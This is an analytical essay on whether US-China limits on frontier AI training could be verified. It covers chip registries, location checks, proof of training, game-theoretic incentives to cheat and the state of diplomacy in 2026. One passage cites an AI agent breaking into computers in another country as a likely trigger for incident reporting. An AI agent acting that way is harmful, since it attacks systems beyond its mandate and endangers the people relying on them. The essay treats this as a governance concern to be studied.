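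The frontier run is about 80 times larger than the training run in Koonin's example. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, or fragment of a word, in the training data. With 70 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens, Koonin's model would need 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which about 2,000 chips drawing 3 megawatts could do in 90 days. A commercial data centre could easily fit this in among its other work, so Koonin is right about the model he chose.

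Finding a large building does not show what it is used for. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a review of 20 ways to monitor or control AI hardware, notes that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation. No published study reports how often such detection would raise a false alarm. But few buildings in any country draw 225 megawatts for computing, so inspectors would have only a few to ask about.

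### Better algorithms, dispersed training and copied weights

Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computing power. The table assumes that the amount needed falls by two-thirds each year, in line with some past estimates, and that the state still uses H100s.

| Years from now | Chips needed for the same capability | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 160,000 | 225 MW |
| 1 | 54,000 | 75 MW |
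| 2 | 18,000 | 25 MW |
| 3 | 6,000 | 8 MW |
| 4 | 2,000 | 3 MW |

After four years, the run is as easy to hide as the one in Koonin's example. But Ansari reports that the computing power used for frontier training has doubled about every six months. Inspectors could therefore probably keep finding the largest runs for some years, even as they lost the ability to stop anyone from repeating the old ones. This favours an agreement that slows frontier development over one that tries to prevent a particular capability permanently.

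A state could also spread a training run over many sites. If it divided the 160,000 chips among 40 data centres, each would have 4,000 chips and draw under 6 megawatts. Training across distant sites used to be impractical because the chips exchange so much data, but start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion weights across continents over ordinary internet connections. In one project, the sites synchronised only once every 38 minutes. Ansari says it is unclear whether these methods can keep up with the frontier. They also don't reduce the number of chips needed, so a state that evaded satellite detection would still have to account for all 160,000.

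Copied weights are a harder problem. A country could keep to a limit on training and still run a dangerous model that it had stolen or downloaded. A model with a trillion weights takes up two terabytes, which fits in the memory of 25 H100 chips, and nobody would notice so few. Running thousands of AI agents at once would take far more chips. A treaty on training therefore also has to require developers to guard their weights, and it has no effect on models already published.

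### Which checks are ready

Ansari sorts the mechanisms by how close engineers are to making them work. The table shows those that matter most for a treaty.

| Check | What it could establish | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to data centres | Whether a site holds the equipment its owner declared | Usable now |
| Power and heat monitoring | Where large data centres are | Usable now for large sites |
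| Cloud providers' workload records | Who uses many chips, and roughly for what | Usable now if the provider cooperates |
| Chip registry | Who should have each chip | Near-term |
| Location reporting | Whether a chip is where its owner says | Near-term |
| Counters built into chips | How much computing a chip has done | Needs research |
| Proof of training | Whether a declared run is what the developer says | Needs research |
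| Joint electronic approval of large runs | Consent of every party before training begins | Speculative |

A chip registry would give every advanced chip an identity and record each change of owner, much as nuclear inspectors account for uranium. It is practical because so few factories make these chips. Ansari counts fewer than two dozen, as of 2023, that could make chips of the 14-nanometre generation or better. Inspectors would not have to look at every chip. Suppose a state has diverted 5% of its registered chips to a secret site, and inspectors pick 60 serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips. The chance that at least one is missing is

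1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 95%

The calculation applies only to registered chips. China makes some of its own, so a registry would also need records from Chinese factories, and the United States would worry that some chips were missing from those records.

Location reporting relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends a chip a coded message, the chip uses a secret key to reply, and the server times the exchange. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a reply within 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away, because the signal has to travel both ways. A reply from Shanghai would take at least 25 milliseconds. The owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its replies, but can't make it seem nearer unless someone extracts the key and replies from another machine. Ansari cites an estimate that the system would need several dozen servers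 and cost under $1 million over several years. H100 chips already have secure hardware that could run it.

Cloud providers' billing records show how many chips a customer uses and for how long. Software that analysed such records, along with measurements of power and network traffic, recognised AI training with 95% accuracy in tests. If secret training is rare, however, most of the software's alarms could be false. For example, inspectors might check 10,000 large jobs, of which 100 are secret training runs. If the software misclassified 5% of each kind, it would flag 95 secret runs and 495 other jobs, so about five in six alarms would be false. No one has systematically tested the software against customers who disguise their work.

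Inspectors who know where chips are still need a way to check what the chips have computed. In a proof of training, a developer saves copies of the model's weights at intervals, along with a record of the data it used. An inspector picks a few intervals, repeats that part of the training on computers that both sides trust, and checks that the result matches. If the declared runs don't account for all the time the chips were working, inspectors can ask the developer to explain the rest. The method is still at the research stage, and nobody has shown that a determined cheat couldn't forge the records.

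Counters inside the chips would be more direct. H100s already count their own operations, but Nvidia built these counters to find faults, and an owner could probably falsify them. Ansari cites an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take four more years before enough chips have them. If work began in early 2027, the counters would come into wide use between 2032 and 2035. Ansari expects chipmaking to stay concentrated enough for governments to insist on such hardware until sometime between 2032 and 2036, so there is little time to spare.

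No chip in a rival's possession is completely secure. A national laboratory can open one and alter its circuits, but it can't practically do this to thousands. Ansari therefore recommends aiming for chips that show evidence of tampering, which inspectors can find by examining a sample. These readiness ratings are one researcher's judgement of published work, and they cover only engineering. No technical obstacle prevents inspectors from visiting a data centre now, but China or the United States would have to let them near military work and commercial secrets.

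Inspectors would therefore have something to inspect in frontier training at present, contrary to Koonin's claim. With the available checks, they could detect a large secret project but could not measure exactly what each side has trained.

### When cheating pays

Koonin's argument about self-interest would hold even if inspections were fairly good. He expects states to be more tempted to cheat as AI becomes more important to military power.

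A simple game shows the difficulty. Two states, A and B, each decide whether to restrain their developers or race. The numbers are invented and represent how much each state values each outcome, with A's value first.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If state B restrains its AI developers, state A gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by restraining its own. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by restraint. A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 1, although both would have got 3 if both had shown restraint. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

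Now suppose inspectors catch a cheat with probability *p*, early enough for the other side to start racing again. The cheat then gets 1 instead of 4. Other countries also impose a trade penalty that costs it *F*. If *T* is the value of cheating undetected, which is 4 in the table, a state whose rival keeps the agreement expects

*T* × (1 − *p*) + (1 − *F*) × *p*

from cheating. This is no more than the 3 it gets from restraint if

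*p* ≥ (*T* − 3) / (*T* − 1 + *F*)

| Value of cheating undetected (*T*) | Chance of detection needed without a trade penalty | Chance needed with a penalty of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33% | 20% |
| 10 | 78% | 64% |

Quite unreliable checks are enough when the prize is modest, because a state that detects cheating can respond, but when the prize is large, inspectors have to catch most cheats even if partners impose penalties. The second row is Koonin's case, and it could describe a world in which leaders believe the winner will dominate everyone else. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* (Frudd, 2026) reports that President Trump said in November that "whoever wins SI wins", where "SI" stands for "super intelligence", his administration's term for AI.

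Checks don't guarantee that an agreement gets started. With a 50% chance of detection and a penalty of 2, the game becomes:

| | B restrains | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0.5, 1.5 |
| A cheats | 1.5, 0.5 | 1, 1 |

A now prefers to restrain its developers if it expects B to do the same, but it still prefers to cheat if it expects B to cheat. Each government therefore has to believe the other means to comply. Small agreements that both sides keep could help build that belief.

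Whether states would keep an agreement depends largely on how dangerous their leaders think the technology is. If a government believed that winning the race carried a 60% chance of a disaster with a payoff of 0, the value of cheating undetected would fall from 4 to 1.6. It would then prefer restraint even without inspectors, as long as its rival also held back. Evidence about the risks can therefore change a government's incentives as much as better inspections can.

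The United States could threaten to cut off China's access to advanced chips if China broke an agreement, but it already restricts those chips, and China loses nothing more by cheating if the restrictions apply anyway. To use chips as an incentive, Washington would have to relax some controls while China complied. China could likewise threaten to withhold rare earths. Smaller countries can add to the pressure, though neither superpower depends heavily on any one of them.

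Koonin's historical examples support a more moderate conclusion than his. Countries did miss or abandon climate targets, and the Soviet Union ran a large biological weapons programme after joining the convention that banned such weapons, which had no provision for inspectors. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does provide for inspections. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that as many as 25 countries could have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but nine have them today. The Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer also worked well. It restricted trade with countries outside it, but compliance was also fairly cheap because industry had found affordable substitutes, and there is no obvious substitute for AI.

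Koonin adds that democracies would comply openly, while authoritarian states could treat compliance as optional. A secret training run would indeed be more likely to be exposed in California, where employees talk to journalists, than in a Chinese military laboratory. That is a good reason for Washington to reject an agreement that relies on trust. It is a weaker reason to reject a limit on training runs that need 160,000 chips, because monitoring through chip records and satellites doesn't depend on a free press.

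### How much people would have to give up

Koonin's third objection, that no elected government could sustain limits that deny people such benefits, is a strong argument against stopping AI progress indefinitely. But a limit on the largest training runs would let hospitals keep the models they already use and let researchers build specialised ones. Training AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took a tiny fraction of the computing power of a frontier run. Patients would lose whatever a more capable general model would have discovered during the delay, and that loss would grow each year.

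Investors have more immediate reasons to object. Frudd reports that after the November summit Trump told a reporter he was open to "reasonable" rules, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". A limit on frontier runs would reduce the value of data centres that companies have already committed to pay for, and these companies can lobby harder than future patients. Koonin is therefore right to predict political resistance, even if oncologists and farmers don't lead it.

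### Narrow bans and wide limits

The narrow agreements that Koonin accepts would cover AI-assisted design of biological and chemical weapons, attacks on nuclear command systems, and lethal weapons that operate without meaningful human control. His model is DNA order screening, in which companies that make DNA check each order against a list of dangerous sequences, so a government can verify that they do this without inspecting anyone's computers.

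States would give up little under such agreements, so they would have less reason to cheat. But many of the forbidden acts are harder to detect than a frontier training run. A team could use an existing model to design a pathogen on a few dozen chips, and satellites can't show whether an officer or a program chose a target. DNA screening works because the designer eventually needs a physical product, though Koonin warns that AI may design sequences that screening lists would miss. A limit on the largest training runs therefore does better on Koonin's own test of verifiability than some of the narrow bans he prefers, but states would be more tempted to break it.

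Ansari summarises a much wider system that Haydn Belfield, an AI governance researcher, proposed in 2025. It combines domestic rules tied to computing power, an inspection agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and a joint frontier project led by the United States and its allies. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to build them, accepted inspections and got help with civilian nuclear power. A chip agreement would presumably offer a similar bargain, with access to advanced chips in return for checks on their use. In one version, a large training run could begin only after every party had approved it electronically. If a party diverted chips, the others could refuse to renew the licences that keep those chips working.

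The bargain depends on a few countries controlling the supply, and it becomes less attractive to China as China makes more of its own chips. Importers may also object to hardware that foreigners can switch off. Belfield accepts that such institutions could take years or decades to build. An agreement to report chip locations could begin much sooner, but it would not limit anything by itself.

Others also want more than narrow bans. Niall Ferguson, a historian whose paper Koonin discusses, calls for a rapid US–China détente built on AI arms control. OpenAI called for an international organisation in June 2026, and the open letter "Pacing the Frontier" is a related proposal. Amodei's September essay proposed that outside evaluators first work inside the companies, that the companies then coordinate their pace, and that governments eventually cooperate worldwide. The early steps need no treaty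 and would give experts practice at checking what developers do. But China would learn little from evaluators inside American companies unless it could trust them, and those evaluators could not tell the US government what Chinese companies were doing.

### A coalition of democracies and its critics

In his June 2026 essay, Amodei proposed that democracies form a coalition before the rest of the world joins. Members would coordinate their safety rules, help defend one another, reject AI-powered repression, and share chips and chipmaking equipment while denying them to adversaries. The coalition would admit countries that met its standards, and Amodei hopes the advantages of membership would eventually draw in everyone.

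In the game above, exclusion works as a trade penalty, which could be heavy if the coalition controls the chip supply. Exclusion is a good way to bring in countries that need chips and have no frontier developers. It is less likely to work on China, which has its own developers and a growing chip industry.

Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, objects that a catastrophe would not stop at the coalition's borders and that inspectors need access to places their governments distrust. The IAEA's system was meant for rivals as well as friends. He recommends a UN General Assembly process on verification, in which the countries most exposed to biological and cyber risks would help write the standards. He concedes that a decade of negotiations on biological weapons inspections failed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. He takes this as a reason to start early,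 but it also suggests that a process involving so many countries may be too slow for frontier AI.

Other critics think the coalition would make rivalry worse. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* calls the plan "Cold War logic in AI clothing". *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum about Amodei's earlier writing, says he ignores the security dilemma, in which one country's defensive measures look aggressive to another, which then arms itself. If China's leaders think the coalition intends to hold them back permanently, they will expect to gain less from restraint, so the 3 in the table, which makes an agreement worth keeping, may fall towards 1.

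The Chinese government reacted much as these critics would have predicted. Amodei wrote in his September essay that pacing AI worldwide would require cooperation with China, but that the United States should keep its chip controls. A foreign ministry spokesman replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance, according to KNBA's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The state-run Global Times called the essay a veiled attempt at containment. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked how China is supposed to cooperate on frontier safety while the United States restricts its computing power.

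But Beijing did not dismiss the risks. In the same week, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned that foreign AI could find software flaws on a large scale and threaten China's critical infrastructure. He was mainly worried about American models, while Amodei fears Chinese ones. Each side therefore has a reason to want limits on the other, which is at least a starting point for negotiation.

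### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of accidents, but not to limit development. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed the system to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September, and that the talks left out chip controls. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the exchange as part of trade consultations. Within a week, both governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one refers to "super intelligence" and the Chinese one to AI.

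The planned US-China incident channel depends on national reporting laws, which each country can pass alone. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says each government must first require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two must then agree which ones to pass on. He suggests that an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country would be a likely trigger. The United States has no such federal requirement. OpenAI took 83 days to tell Australia about the Medicare breach, and a hotline would not have shortened that delay if Washington hadn't known either.

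On 10 November Bessent said that the dialogue, which was also to cover testing methods, should prevent misunderstandings between the two countries, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen nine days later, and Bessent then announced that they had agreed that AI should not take major military actions without human involvement. This is broader than the similar understanding Biden and Xi reached in 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no written statement from the talks that mentions the new agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained what counts as a major action or how anyone would monitor compliance.

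China's published account is consistent with Bessent's but more general. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua as reporting that Xi wanted the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control". Trump said both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", although he had told the same summit that he opposed global rules that would restrain AI. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that Washington had tightened its chip controls days before the meeting and that China's commerce ministry threatened to retaliate.

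The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that officials had scheduled the next round of the AI dialogue for 27 November. It is unclear whether they met. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the September round and also run the trade talks, so a dispute over tariffs or chips could easily interrupt the AI dialogue.

Wider diplomacy has produced forums for discussion but no inspectors. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Both cover only non-military AI and have no power to bind developers. In September, 22 leaders asked UN members to explore a stronger institution, but neither the United States nor China has committed to joining one. China's own organisation in Shanghai, which it first proposed in 2025, would need American consent to check frontier training in the United States.

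Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), and they still have tariffs to settle. A realistic next step on AI would be a written list of the incidents each side must report, which would not require either government to slow its developers or admit an inspector.
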